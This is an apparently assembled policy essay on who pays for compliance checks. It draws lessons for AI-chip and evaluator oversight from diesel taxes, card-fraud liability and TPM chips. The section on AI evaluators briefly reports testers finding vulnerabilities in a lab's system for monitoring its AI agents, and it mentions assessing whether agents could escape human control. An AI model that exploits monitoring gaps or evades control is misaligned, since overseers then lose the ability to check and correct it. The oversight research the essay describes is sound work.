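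Diesel tax is easy to evade because heating oil and farm fuel are nearly the same product as diesel but are exempt from road tax. A filling station can buy the untaxed fuel and sell it to truckers. There are also thousands of stations, so a state that can afford 100 audits a year would need 50 years to audit 5,000 of them once, but it could audit each of 50 terminal suppliers twice a year. A large supplier also has a valuable licence to lose, and an auditor can compare its records with those of the refineries and pipelines that deliver its fuel.

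Fuel smugglers once used shell companies much as chip smugglers do now. In a "daisy chain", they passed untaxed fuel through several companies on paper. One of these companies claimed on an invoice that it had paid the tax, then disappeared before the authorities could collect it. Collecting the tax at the terminal, before the first shell company buys the fuel, removes this opportunity.

The US federal government moved its diesel tax to the terminal in 1994, shortly after it began requiring suppliers to dye untaxed fuel. Marion and Muehlegger found in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation* (2008) that sales of taxed diesel rose by about a quarter after the dye rule, while sales of untaxed heating oil fell by a similar amount. The dye let roadside inspectors test the fuel in a truck's tank, which made cheating harder even after the fuel had left the terminal.

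The state comparison is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because the states weren't chosen at random. A state that moved its tax upstream might have hired more investigators in the same year, which would also have raised revenue and prices. But the comparison isolates one change better, since the tax itself stayed the same when the duty to pay it moved.

### How AI evaluators get paid

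Outside evaluators test what an AI model can do and how well a lab's safeguards work. In 2026, some get their money from donations, some from taxes and some from fees the labs pay.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals. It also receives money from the UK AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so an evaluator can raise a lot of money without charging labs.

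METR has also become stricter about individual donors. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an earlier post on its fundraising, elizabethbarnes said METR was open to gifts from lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation from an employee of a frontier AI company. The labs still affect its costs. In the earlier post, elizabethbarnes complained that their soaring salaries made it harder to recruit researchers.

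METR still depends on the labs for things that donors can't buy. The labs give it large amounts of free computing on their models, and only they can let it test unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses the terms on which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. But a company could withdraw without any announcement at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and it could remove such information from the report.

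METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these terms and its later decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". The most serious weakness seems to be that a company could leave silently. A reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part for a month and withdrew when the results looked bad, whereas the regulator in Gujarat knew which plants had filed no audit.

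This dependence hasn't stopped METR from publishing criticism. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI had let them test the system for three weeks. Labs have good reason to invite a demanding evaluator when they want to fix their problems, but they can choose somebody else if they mainly want a clean report.

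Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched another nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), in January 2026. It develops standards for audits of AI labs but doesn't sell audits. *Fortune* reported at the time that it had raised $7.5 million, including gifts from current and former lab employees below executive level. These gifts matter less than they would if AVERI passed or failed particular labs, though the standards it writes could also favour a lab.

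Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government and has put its budget at £66 million a year. A lab can't threaten to cut that budget, but the institute has relied on voluntary agreements with labs to test models before release. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain might also prefer not to offend them, a pressure that private donors don't create.

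Labs pay some evaluators directly. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. That rule prevents a lab from making payment conditional on a favorable result, but an evaluator can still worry about losing next year's contract, the same problem the Gujarat auditors had.

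Contracts can protect what an evaluator publishes. According to *Support us*, the research group Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts a partnership. Disclosing who funds the work also matters. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's difficult mathematics benchmark, but many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems didn't know this until after OpenAI announced a record score on it. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open. Nobody showed that the funding distorted the score, but outsiders found the score harder to trust.

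State proposals for licensed verifiers would create a market closer to Gujarat's original one. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The bill didn't pass that year, but Fathom, the nonprofit behind the idea, has kept promoting "independent verification organizations" in other states.

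| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Does anyone repeat the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary audit | Plant | Plant | No |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Yes, 20% of readings |
| METR | Lab and METR agree | Donors, plus free computing from labs | Not routinely |
| UK AI Security Institute | Lab and institute agree | Taxpayers | Not routinely |
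| Evaluator under contract to a lab | Lab | Lab | Not routinely |
| Licensed verifier, as in SB 813 | Lab, from approved organisations | Probably the lab | The state could require it |

Licensing verifiers does little by itself. Gujarat's auditors were licensed and professionally qualified, and could be struck off, but they still reported false passes. Legal protection would make a certificate more valuable, which would give a lab even more reason to look for a lenient verifier. A state could reduce this problem by assigning the verifiers itself and paying another team to repeat some of their tests.

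METR and the British institute have solved the payment problem, but labs still control access. No existing arrangement has all the features of the Gujarat scheme. Readers of the two organizations' reports have to rely more on the evaluator's character than the Gujarat regulator relied on the character of its auditors, though that doesn't make the reports unreliable.

### What would work for chips and clouds

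The Gujarat scheme would suit inspections of data centres better than evaluations of models. An inspector can count chips and read their serial numbers, and a second team can repeat the count a week later. A judgement about whether an AI agent could escape human control is much harder to repeat. There are also enough data centres and inspection firms to make random assignment meaningful, but only a few labs train the most advanced models. Labs would be better suited to a variation that Duflo and colleagues suggest, in which a regulator assigns an auditor for several years if the auditor needs a long time to understand the client.

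The diesel results suggest collecting the money from the few large companies that design chips. A government could charge them $100 for each exported chip, which would raise $50 million a year on 500,000 chips. If an inspection cost $20,000, visiting 1,000 data centres once a year and repeating a fifth of the visits would cost $24 million. The designers would probably pass on part of the charge, but cloud providers could not avoid it by hiding chips or hiring a cheap inspector.

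Collecting a charge upstream doesn't prevent evasion further down the chain, though. A state has its diesel tax once the fuel leaves the terminal, whoever buys it next, but a chip can leave the designer legally and go to China two years later. Somebody has to keep checking it. A designer such as Nvidia isn't an ideal choice, even if it writes the best software, because it earns money from the customers whose chips it would have to report missing. A regulator could let Nvidia run the checks, but read the raw results itself and inspect a random sample of the sites that passed.

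Those visits would need to be unannounced. Gujarat's auditors made appointments, so a plant could turn on its filters for the visit. A data centre with a week's notice could borrow chips from another site and return them after the count. Inspectors could limit this by visiting linked sites on the same day and checking serial numbers against the chip designer's sales records.

The regulator must also be able to punish the violations that inspectors find. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and the plants most likely to face this penalty cleaned up the most. The US Commerce Department can't switch off a data centre in Malaysia, but it can refuse export licences for the owner's next order. That is a serious threat to a neocloud that needs new chips every year, but almost no threat to a shell company that planned to buy only once.

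Identity checks at cloud providers have a similar weakness. A provider that chooses its own verification company has a reason to prefer one that approves customers quickly. A regulator could test the checks by sending in applicants with false papers, at random and without warning. Testing a few giant cloud companies would cost little, but testing hundreds of small ones would cost much more, and a smuggler would probably try the small ones first.

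## Payment-card data on security mandates and shifted liability

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have made other companies pay for security in two ways. They wrote data-protection duties into their contracts, and in October 2015 they made American shops without chip terminals pay for much of the counterfeit fraud that banks used to cover. Banks count card fraud in dollars, so the effects of these measures are easier to measure than those of most security rules.

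A card payment involves five parties. When a cardholder buys a $100 jacket, the merchant sends the card details to its own bank, which passes them through the network to the bank that issued the card, called the issuing bank. If the issuing bank approves the purchase, the merchant typically ends up with about $98. Most of the other $2 is an interchange fee paid to the issuing bank, and the rest goes to the network and the merchant's bank.

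Before chip cards, the issuing bank usually paid when a thief used a counterfeit card in a shop, provided the merchant had followed the network's rules. The merchant usually paid for fraud online or by telephone, where nobody could inspect the card. The issuing bank collects from a merchant by filing a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant's bank, and that bank then takes it from the merchant. Cardholders rarely paid much, because American law limits their losses if they report the fraud promptly.

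### PCI DSS, a mandate enforced by contract

PCI DSS is a security standard for firms that handle card data. Five card networks introduced it in 2004, and a council they founded now maintains it. Its twelve groups of requirements include encrypting card numbers, limiting which employees can see them, keeping logs and testing for weaknesses.

The networks have no direct contract with most shops, so they impose the standard on the merchants' banks, which impose it on the merchants. The networks collect fines the same way. After hackers broke into the systems of the shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected about $13 million from Genesco's two banks, and the banks collected it from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that the penalties had no valid basis. Nvidia could similarly hold server makers responsible for the cloud companies that buy Nvidia chips from them.

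The cost of compliance depends heavily on a merchant's size. A small shop fills in a questionnaire once a year, and its payment processor often charges it around $100 for the compliance programme, plus a monthly penalty if it doesn't file. A merchant with more than six million transactions a year on one network needs a full assessment. In a 2008 survey by the research firm Gartner, merchants in that group had spent an average of $2.7 million on compliance, not counting assessors' fees. If two merchants each spent that amount, one with six million transactions would pay 45 cents per transaction, and one with 600 million would pay less than half a cent.

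A small online shop can avoid most of the security work by letting a payment company collect the card numbers, so that the shop never holds them. The shop then pays for security through its processing fee, and the payment company does the work once for thousands of customers. Small cloud providers could buy identity checks from a specialist in the same way.

The best-known surveys of PCI DSS compliance come from Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells PCI DSS assessments and so benefits if companies worry about their compliance. It found that 55% of the organisations it examined met every requirement in 2016, 28% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. Its sample is mostly large organisations that had hired an assessor, and a single missing control counts as a failure. The figures show that companies that had passed an annual assessment often let something lapse before the next one, but they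 don't show that most merchants ignored the standard.

Merchants choose and pay their own assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did. An assessor certified the retailer Target as compliant in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. A merchant can meet a standard and still have a weakness, so one breach doesn't prove the assessor was lenient. But nobody routinely repeats an assessor's tests, and a thorough investigation usually happens only after a theft.

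### How the 2015 liability shift worked

The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data for every purchase, so anyone who copies it can make a working duplicate. A card's chip produces a new code for each purchase, much as an AI chip signs a new random number each time a server checks it. The protection works only if the card has a chip and the terminal can read it. A bank gains little from issuing chip cards if shops can't read them, and before 2015 a shop that bought a chip terminal mainly saved money for banks.

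The networks dealt with this by assigning the loss to the side that had fallen behind. Suppose a thief copies the stripe of a real card and uses the copy to buy a $500 television in a shop:

| Does the real card have a chip? | Can the shop's terminal read chips? | Who paid before October 2015 | Who paid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Issuing bank | Issuing bank |
| No | Yes | Issuing bank | Issuing bank |
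| Yes | No | Issuing bank | Merchant |
| Yes | Yes | Issuing bank | Issuing bank |

Only the third row changed. In the fourth row the fraud normally fails anyway, because the copied stripe indicates that the card has a chip and the terminal then requires the chip. The rule was also easy to apply. The payment record shows whether the card had a chip and what the terminal could read, so the banks didn't have to argue about who had been careless.

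The liability shift let each shop decide whether to buy a new terminal, whereas a mandate would have made them all buy one. A café that sold $4 coffees and almost never saw a counterfeit card could keep its old terminal and accept the risk, while an electronics shop had good reason to upgrade at once. If a terminal costs $300 and lasts five years, it pays for itself in a shop that would otherwise lose more than $60 a year.

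Estimates of the cost differed widely. The research firm Javelin expected new terminals to cost merchants about $6.75 billion and new cards to cost banks about $1.4 billion. The National Retail Federation, a trade body that objected to the networks' plan, put the merchants' cost at $30 billion or more, counting software, installation and training. A basic terminal cost a few hundred dollars, but a supermarket chain also had to connect hundreds of them to its own checkout software.

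Fuel pumps were the hardest terminals to upgrade. Fitting a chip reader to a pump could cost several thousand dollars, and replacing an old pump could cost well over $10,000. The networks first gave filling stations until October 2017, then extended the deadline to October 2020 and again to April 2021. Until then, issuing banks kept covering most counterfeit fraud at pumps, so the delay worked as a subsidy from the banks to the filling stations. It also left thieves a place to use copied cards.

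### How quickly merchants and banks adopted chips

Visa published regular counts of American merchant locations that accepted chip cards and of its own cards that had chips:

| Date | Merchant locations | Share of storefronts | Visa chip cards | Share of Visa cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 392,000 | about 9% | 159 million | about 22% |
| March 2017 | 2.3 million | about 50% | about 450 million | about 62% |
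| December 2017 | 2.7 million | 59% | 481 million | 67% |
| December 2018 | 3.1 million | 68% | 511 million | 71% |
| June 2019 | 3.7 million | 80% | 521 million | 72% |

The figures marked "about" are calculations from Visa's other numbers. The counts come from four Visa updates: Visa (2017) for March 2017, Visa (2017) for December 2017, Visa (2018) and Visa (2019). Visa wanted the programme to look successful, but it could see which terminals were sending it chip payments, so the counts are probably reliable.

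Chips also had to be used. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a Federal Reserve study (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), found that chip payments rose from 3.2% of in-person card spending in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. They passed half in 2017 (Federal Reserve, 2018). By 2022, 68% of in-person card payments used an inserted chip and another 20% were contactless (Atlanta Fed, *Contactless Pay Still Not Norm*, 2024).

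The timing suggests that the liability shift sped up adoption, but no comparable group of American shops kept the old rule. Some merchants would have bought chip terminals anyway when their old ones wore out. If a terminal normally lasts seven years, ordinary replacement would have converted about half of the remaining shops by June 2019. Most of the rise to 80% could therefore have happened without the shift, but only if chip terminals had still become the normal replacement, and the shift was a large part of why they did.

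New terminals also needed certification before they could take chip payments, and Robbins LLP's *Credit Card Chip Settlement* says that some merchants had bought terminals but could not get them certified in time. Robbins LLP represented the merchants in a lawsuit over the shift, so it had reason to stress this problem. But once a merchant has bought the terminal, the threat of liability can't make it do much more, and it pays for the fraud while it waits for certification.

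### Did the fraud go away or go online?

According to Visa, counterfeit fraud was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015 at merchants that had upgraded to chip terminals, and 62% lower across all American merchants. Some thieves may have moved to shops without chip terminals, but Visa's summary doesn't establish this because it omits the upgraded merchants' share of the original fraud. If that share was 80%, losses at the remaining merchants must have risen by almost 40% to produce the overall figure, but if it was 71%, those losses were roughly unchanged.

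The Federal Reserve's survey of card networks covers online fraud as well:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit-card fraud | $3.05bn | $2.62bn |
| All in-person fraud | $3.68bn | $2.91bn |
| All remote fraud | $3.40bn | $4.57bn |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 |

Remote fraud, which is mostly online, rose by $1.17 billion from 2015 to 2016. The figures imply that remote card spending rose by 11% over the same period, from about $2.2 trillion to $2.44 trillion. At the 2015 fraud rate, that growth alone would have raised remote fraud by about $0.37 billion, to $3.77 billion. A higher fraud rate accounts for the other $0.8 billion.

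Fraud in shops was about $0.88 billion lower than it would have been at the 2015 rate. If the online fraud rate rose only because thieves moved there from shops, they made up about 90% of their lost income.

That figure is probably too high, because online fraud was getting worse before the chips arrived. Remote fraud on debit cards rose by $6.44 per $10,000 between 2012 and 2015, or about $2.15 a year. If remote fraud in general was following that trend, displacement would explain only about $0.27 billion of the increase in 2016, or 30% of the saving in shops. This lower figure is also rough, because it applies the debit-card trend to all cards, and the 2012 figure comes from a different survey that multiplied a single month's fraud by twelve.

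A range of 30% to 90% is wide, but it rules out two popular views, that chips simply removed the fraud and that they explain all of the growth online. Gerdes and colleagues also mention a growing supply of more sophisticated online fraud techniques, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from two years of data.

Later figures are harder to interpret because online shopping grew. Federal Reserve counts imply that Americans made about 19 billion remote card payments in 2015 and 36 billion in 2019. Total debit fraud at large banks rose from $7.80 per $10,000 spent in 2011 to $17.63 in 2023, and more than half of the 2023 losses came from purchases made without the card present. These figures don't show that chips failed, because fraud in shops might also have grown if thieves could still have copied every card.

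### Who bears the losses now

The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, a report on debit cards issued by banks with more than $10 billion in assets, shows how the division of fraud losses changed. Each dollar amount below is a party's share of losses multiplied by the total fraud rate.

| Who bore the loss | Share in 2011 | Share in 2023 | Loss per $10,000 spent, 2011 | Loss per $10,000 spent, 2023 |
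|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing banks | 59.8% | 28.3% | $4.66 | $4.99 |
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% | $2.99 | $8.80 |
| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 21.8% | about $0.14 | $3.84 |

The banks' share of the losses fell by more than half, but their losses per dollar of spending rose slightly. Merchants and cardholders bore nearly all of the increase in fraud.

The liability shift probably explains some of the change. The issuing banks' share of fraud losses barely moved between 2011 and 2015, then fell from 58% to 42% in two years, according to figures from an earlier Federal Reserve report quoted in Rippleshot's *Fed Report Shares Data On Issuer Debit Card Fraud Losses*. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the merchants' larger share over the whole period to online shopping, where merchants bore 65% of the losses in 2023. Online merchants would have borne most of those losses under the old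 rule too.

The rise for cardholders is more surprising, since the law protects them. Prepaid cards partly explain it. Fraud on these cards reached $313 per $10,000 in 2023, and cardholders bore 56% of it. Someone who loses the balance of a gift card may have no bank account through which to dispute the loss and little chance of a refund.

### How banks recover security costs through fees

Issuing banks also recover some of their fraud costs from merchants through interchange fees. In 2023, federal rules capped a large bank's fee on most debit purchases at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, and allowed one more cent if the bank met fraud-prevention standards. The maximum fee on a $50 purchase, including that extra cent, was 24.5 cents.

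The 0.05% is meant to cover the bank's fraud losses. It equals $5.00 per $10,000 spent, almost exactly the $4.99 that issuing banks lost in 2023. On average, then, merchants paid for the banks' debit fraud as well as their own. Losses vary by bank, and the average includes some cards that the fee limit doesn't cover. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* objects that merchants prepay for fraud through these fees and then absorb half the losses too. The coalition lobbies for lower fees, but its arithmetic here is sound.

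The extra cent is too small to pay for fraud prevention by itself. Only about 11% of debit transactions in 2023 came from banks that spent a cent or less per transaction on it, down from 35% in 2021. But for banks responsible for 99% of transactions, the combined cost of processing, fraud and fraud prevention was below the total fee the rules allowed. A bank could therefore spend more than a cent per transaction on fraud prevention and still profit from the payment.

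Under a fixed allowance, a bank that prevents $1 million of fraud keeps the $1 million, because its fee stays the same. The bank would have little reason to prevent fraud if merchants had to reimburse its actual losses. A government that wanted to compensate cloud providers for identity checks could likewise pay a fixed amount per customer, though it would have to verify that the checks took place.

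But a fixed amount can become outdated. The Federal Reserve's *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2023) found that the processing costs behind the main part of the limit had nearly halved since the original rule. It proposed cutting the 21 cents to 14.4 and the 0.05% to 0.04%, while raising the fraud-prevention amount from 1 cent to 1.3. By December 2025, banks had asked the Fed at least six times to withdraw or delay the changes, according to PPC Land's *Banks profit six times their costs*. Any subsidy for AI compliance could create a similar lobby to keep it after costs fall.

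Merchants can pass their costs on too. If every clothing shop pays two cents more per sale for fraud, most of that probably ends up in the price of clothes, even for customers who pay cash. The Federal Reserve's loss shares show who paid first, but nobody has traced how much of the cost reached shoppers.

### The merchants' lawsuit

In March 2016 a Florida supermarket company and a liquor shop sued the four big networks over the liability shift. The case, *B & R Supermarket v. Visa*, grew to cover about 400,000 merchants that had paid chargebacks under the new rule between October 2015 and September 2017. They argued that the networks had illegally agreed to adopt the same policy on the same date. They said that without the agreement, Visa would have delayed the shift by two years and the others would have followed.

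The networks denied this. Discover said that merchants might not have complied if it had chosen a different date from its larger rivals. American Express said that waiting would have encouraged thieves to switch to its cards. Both are believable reasons why companies might choose the same date without a secret deal. The judge found no direct evidence of an agreement but enough circumstantial evidence for a trial.

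Robbins LLP's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement* (2025) gives both sides' damages estimates. The merchants' expert calculated $1.45 billion, based on a two-year delay in the liability shift. Visa's experts' estimates ranged from $25 million, if the shift should have come three months later for debit cards only, to $1.42 billion for a two-year delay. Since the two-year totals were nearly the same, the two sides disagreed mostly about the length of the delay.

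The $1.45 billion in chargebacks also gives a sense of how much money the liability shift moved. It equals a little over a quarter of two years' counterfeit fraud at the 2016 rate of about $2.6 billion a year, though the share of counterfeit losses that moved to merchants was probably lower because the chargebacks covered some other fraud too. The average merchant in the case had paid about $3,600, far more than a basic terminal costs. A few big retailers may have raised the average, but many of the merchants must have been unable to upgrade in time or unaware of how much they could lose.

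All four networks settled before a trial. Visa agreed to pay $119.7 million and Mastercard $79.8 million, according to Payment Expert's *Visa Mastercard agree $199.5m deal over chargeback rules* (2025). American Express had already agreed to pay $20 million and Discover $12.2 million. The court approved the total of $231.7 million in April 2026. This is about $580 per merchant before lawyers' fees, and 16% of what the merchants' expert had calculated. The networks admitted no wrongdoing, and the liability rule is still in force.

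AI chip designers could face the same problem. If Nvidia required location checks a year before AMD did, smugglers might switch to AMD's chips, so both companies would prefer a common date. But agreeing on one between themselves could lead to an antitrust suit. A date set by law would avoid that risk, which is one advantage of a government mandate over private contracts.

### British and American cash machines

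The idea that liability improves security owes a lot to Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who studied cash-machine fraud in the early 1990s. According to his paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was lying, whereas British banks typically told customers that the system could not be wrong, so the customer must be mistaken, dishonest or the victim of a relative.

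The American rule invited false claims, but they cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. The British approach was worse for security because the banks stopped learning from complaints. When a bank employee stole a customer's card details and used a cash machine near the customer's home, the bank took the location as evidence that the customer had been careless. With no central record of complaints, the bank couldn't see a pattern.

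Official British estimates of the error rate also rose once customers sued. In 1992 a minister claimed that errors affected at most two of three million daily withdrawals. During the lawsuit the official figure rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000, a more than fortyfold increase over the minister's figure. Anderson, who was advising the customers and so wasn't neutral, guessed one in 10,000.

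In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalled being puzzled that American banks spent less on security than British banks while bearing more of the fraud losses. The economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard as the reason, because British banks that could blame their customers became careless and fraud spread. By late 1990, only 300 of at least 1,000 American bank processing centres had installed the hardware that Visa recommended for protecting PINs. Spending is therefore a poor measure of whether liability works, because a bank that pays for its own mistakes has a reason to choose cheap measures that stop fraud over expensive ones that help it win disputes.

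Anderson's evidence came largely from court cases, customers' statements, and interviews with former bank staff and criminals. It explains well how British banks failed, but it can't show how much of the difference in fraud came from the liability rule. The two countries differed in their banks, criminals and police as well as their liability rules.

### Should the party that can prevent the loss pay for it?

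In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore tests Anderson's idea on crimes reported to the FBI. In 2023 victims reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks or other intermediaries are usually liable, such as card fraud and phishing, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which victims usually pay, such as investment scams and fake invoices. Moore argues that banks work hard to stop the crimes they have to pay for, and that criminals move to those that victims pay for.

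The comparison is seriously flawed because people who get their money back have little reason to report the fraud to the FBI. The FBI recorded only $174 million of card and cheque fraud in 2023, whereas the Federal Reserve counted $7.5 billion of card fraud in 2016. The FBI's data therefore omit nearly all of the fraud in one of the categories that Moore uses to show that liability keeps losses low. The crimes also differ in that a bank can block a strange card payment more easily than it can persuade a customer that a new investment adviser is a criminal.

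The trend is a little more convincing. From 2021 to 2023, reported losses fell by 31% in the first group and rose by 72% in the second. If the share of victims who report stayed about the same, under-reporting doesn't explain the difference. But the rise came mostly from investment scams, which could have grown for reasons unrelated to liability.

Moore also describes losing $790 to a false payment request on PayPal. PayPal closed the dispute 18 minutes after opening it, once it had confirmed that Moore authorised the payment. The money didn't leave Moore's bank until more than a day later, so a quick warning could probably have stopped the payment. PayPal would surely have tried harder if the $790 had been its own, though one case can't show how often that happens.

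The chip-card data support a narrower claim than Moore's. Liability worked well in shops because merchants could buy a device that stopped most counterfeit fraud. Online merchants also bore most of their fraud losses, yet their fraud rate went up. They can refuse suspicious orders, but they know much less about the cardholder than the issuing bank. Years before the 2015 shift in shops, the networks offered online merchants a similar bargain through a system called 3-D Secure. If the merchant asks the issuing bank to verify the customer, for example with a code sent to a phone, the bank usually takes over the liability. Many American merchants have avoided it because some customers give up when asked for a code, and the lost sales can cost more than the fraud.

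### What an AI version would need

The easiest AI harm to treat like card fraud is probably the theft of an access key, the password that lets a company's software use an AI model. If a thief steals a key and runs up a $40,000 bill, the invoice shows the loss and the provider's logs show which key the thief used. Both sides can also take precautions, the provider by offering spending limits and the customer by switching them on. A rule copied from chip cards would make the provider pay if it had offered no limit, and the customer pay if it had left the limit off.

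Chip smuggling is harder to detect than card fraud. Cardholders can spot a strange purchase on their monthly statement and complain, but no one receives a similar record when, for example, 50 chips leave Malaysia. Someone would need to compare serial numbers with the chips in the data centre. A liability rule could then assign the loss much as the card networks do. The designer would pay if the missing chip couldn't run a location check, and the cloud provider would pay if the chip could run the check but the provider hadn't run it.

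Chip smuggling also leaves no fraudulent payment to reverse, as there is with card fraud. The smuggler has paid for the chip, so the seller has lost nothing, and the harm is to national security. A government would have to put a price on that harm to make companies liable for it. Suppose a cloud provider with 10,000 chips normally loses 50 to theft or dishonest customers, and checks at $100 per chip would prevent all of those losses. The checks would cost $1 million, so the penalty would have to be at least $20,000 per missing chip to make them worth buying. If the provider lost only five chips, it would have to be at least $200,000 per chip. For an honest company with few losses, simply requiring the checks may be more sensible than such a large penalty.

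Tracing is even harder when a criminal uses an AI model in a cyberattack. The lab may have logs of the requests, but the attacker could have used several models, and investigators would have to decide how much each one contributed. For a biological attack, even a perfect trace wouldn't help much, because no company could pay for the damage.

Card networks protect against companies that disappear by making a shop's bank pay any chargebacks that arrive after the shop closes. Banks therefore investigate new merchants and hold back part of the takings of risky ones. A server maker that had to pay for chips its customers diverted would have the same reason to investigate a new company in Malaysia or demand a deposit. A $30,000 deposit on each chip for three years would cost an honest buyer about $7,200 in interest at 8% a year. If the server maker waived the deposit for chips that responded to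 a location check, most honest buyers would gladly pay $100 to run one.

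## The case history of security chips in personal computers

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip in personal computers that stores secret keys and can identify itself much as a bank card does. It also supports attestation, which means producing a signed statement about the device's software. Nvidia's newest chips do this too. IBM offered a TPM in its ThinkPad laptops from May 2002, and nearly every new Windows PC has one today, but the typical owner never used it for most of the years in between.

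### Who expected to gain

Intel, Microsoft, IBM, HP and Compaq formed an alliance in 1999 to write a standard for the chip, and the alliance became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003. By June 2004 several chipmakers were selling TPMs, according to a Trusted Computing Group briefing (2004).

As a computer starts, the TPM records a fingerprint of the computer's hardware and software, and it can withhold a key if either has changed. This protects the owner against thieves and some viruses. A film studio could also use it to stop owners from copying films, by sending them only to computers whose software blocks copying.

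Ross Anderson, who had studied cash-machine fraud, became one of the best-known critics of the standard. His *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) argued that it would move control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software. Intel wanted the PC to become the centre of home entertainment, so it had to satisfy the studios. Microsoft could use the standard to fight unlicensed copies of its programs and make it harder for paying customers to leave.

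That last effect could cost an owner far more than the chip. Suppose a law firm would have to spend $50,000 to switch from Microsoft Office to a free rival. Microsoft can charge the firm up to about $50,000 in licence fees before switching becomes cheaper. If a thousand clients have sent the firm documents that only Office can open, the firm also needs each client's permission to move them. If getting permission doubled the cost of switching, Microsoft could charge twice as much, and no estimate of hardware costs would include the extra $50,000.

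Anderson's *‘Trusted Computing’ and Competition Policy* also observes that security mechanisms often serve whoever pays for them. Phone companies paid for the security features in digital mobile phones and advertised them as protection for customers. The features stopped criminals from cloning phones, which had cost the companies money, but more criminals then stole phones in the street, which cost customers more. A location check that Nvidia designs and pays for could similarly suit Nvidia better than the government that wants it.

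Supporters of the TPM replied that it could protect an owner's keys and files, and that an objection to copy protection was not an objection to the chip. They have mostly been right so far. Anderson warned that by 2008 owners might find it intolerably costly to turn the technology off, but Microsoft dropped most of the Windows design that would have used it to control films and documents. Streaming services later restricted copying mainly by other means. Anderson correctly expected the TPM to move inside the main processor, and also mentioned that it could make cheating at computer games harder.

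Public protest may partly explain why the worst predictions did not come true. In 1999 Intel gave its Pentium III processor a serial number that software could read, and privacy groups objected. Anderson thought this made Intel pause and look for safety in a consortium. PC makers then usually shipped the TPM switched off, so owners had to choose to use it. Senator Fritz Hollings tried to make such technology compulsory in consumer electronics, but his bill failed.

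### The US military as a customer

In 2006 the US Army decided to require a TPM in all its new computers. "We haven't fully integrated TPM with software yet," an Army technology chief said in Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006). The Army was buying the hardware early so that it would be in place when the software was ready.

The rest of the military followed in July 2007. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007), a policy memo, required a TPM in every new server, desktop, laptop and handheld computer for which one was available. An office that bought a computer without one had to justify the choice in writing.

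The Department of Defense couldn't yet use the TPM for much. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008), staff were not supposed to protect sensitive data with BitLocker, the Windows disk-encryption program that relied on the TPM, because BitLocker had not passed the required government tests. Each part of the department had to buy approved encryption software from its own budget. The purchasing agreements for that software were also open to civilian agencies and states, and had a potential value of more than $79 million. By comparison, TPMs for a million computers would have cost $4 million, at $4 each.

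The military's rule probably didn't create the market. According to eWeek, the largest PC makers already offered TPMs in 2005, when about 20 million shipped. The department said in 2008 that the chip was standard on most new equipment. Even a million military computers a year would have been less than 0.4% of the roughly 270 million PCs sold worldwide in 2007. The rule may have mattered more by giving PC makers a reason to keep the chip in their business PCs while few customers had a use for it.

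Use still lagged in November 2024, when the National Security Agency's *TPM Use Cases* urged defence offices to use the chip for more purposes, such as tracking equipment and checking for tampering with the start-up software.

### From a $4 chip to part of the processor

In 2004 the chipmaker Atmel priced a TPM security chip at $4.00 for orders of 10,000, according to a company announcement on EDACafe. LinuxSecurity's *Crypto chip choices confound PC makers*, from about the same time, gave a typical volume price of under $10. At $4, the chip added 0.4% to the cost of a $1,000 laptop. PC makers included the chip in the price of the machine, so ordinary buyers never saw its cost.

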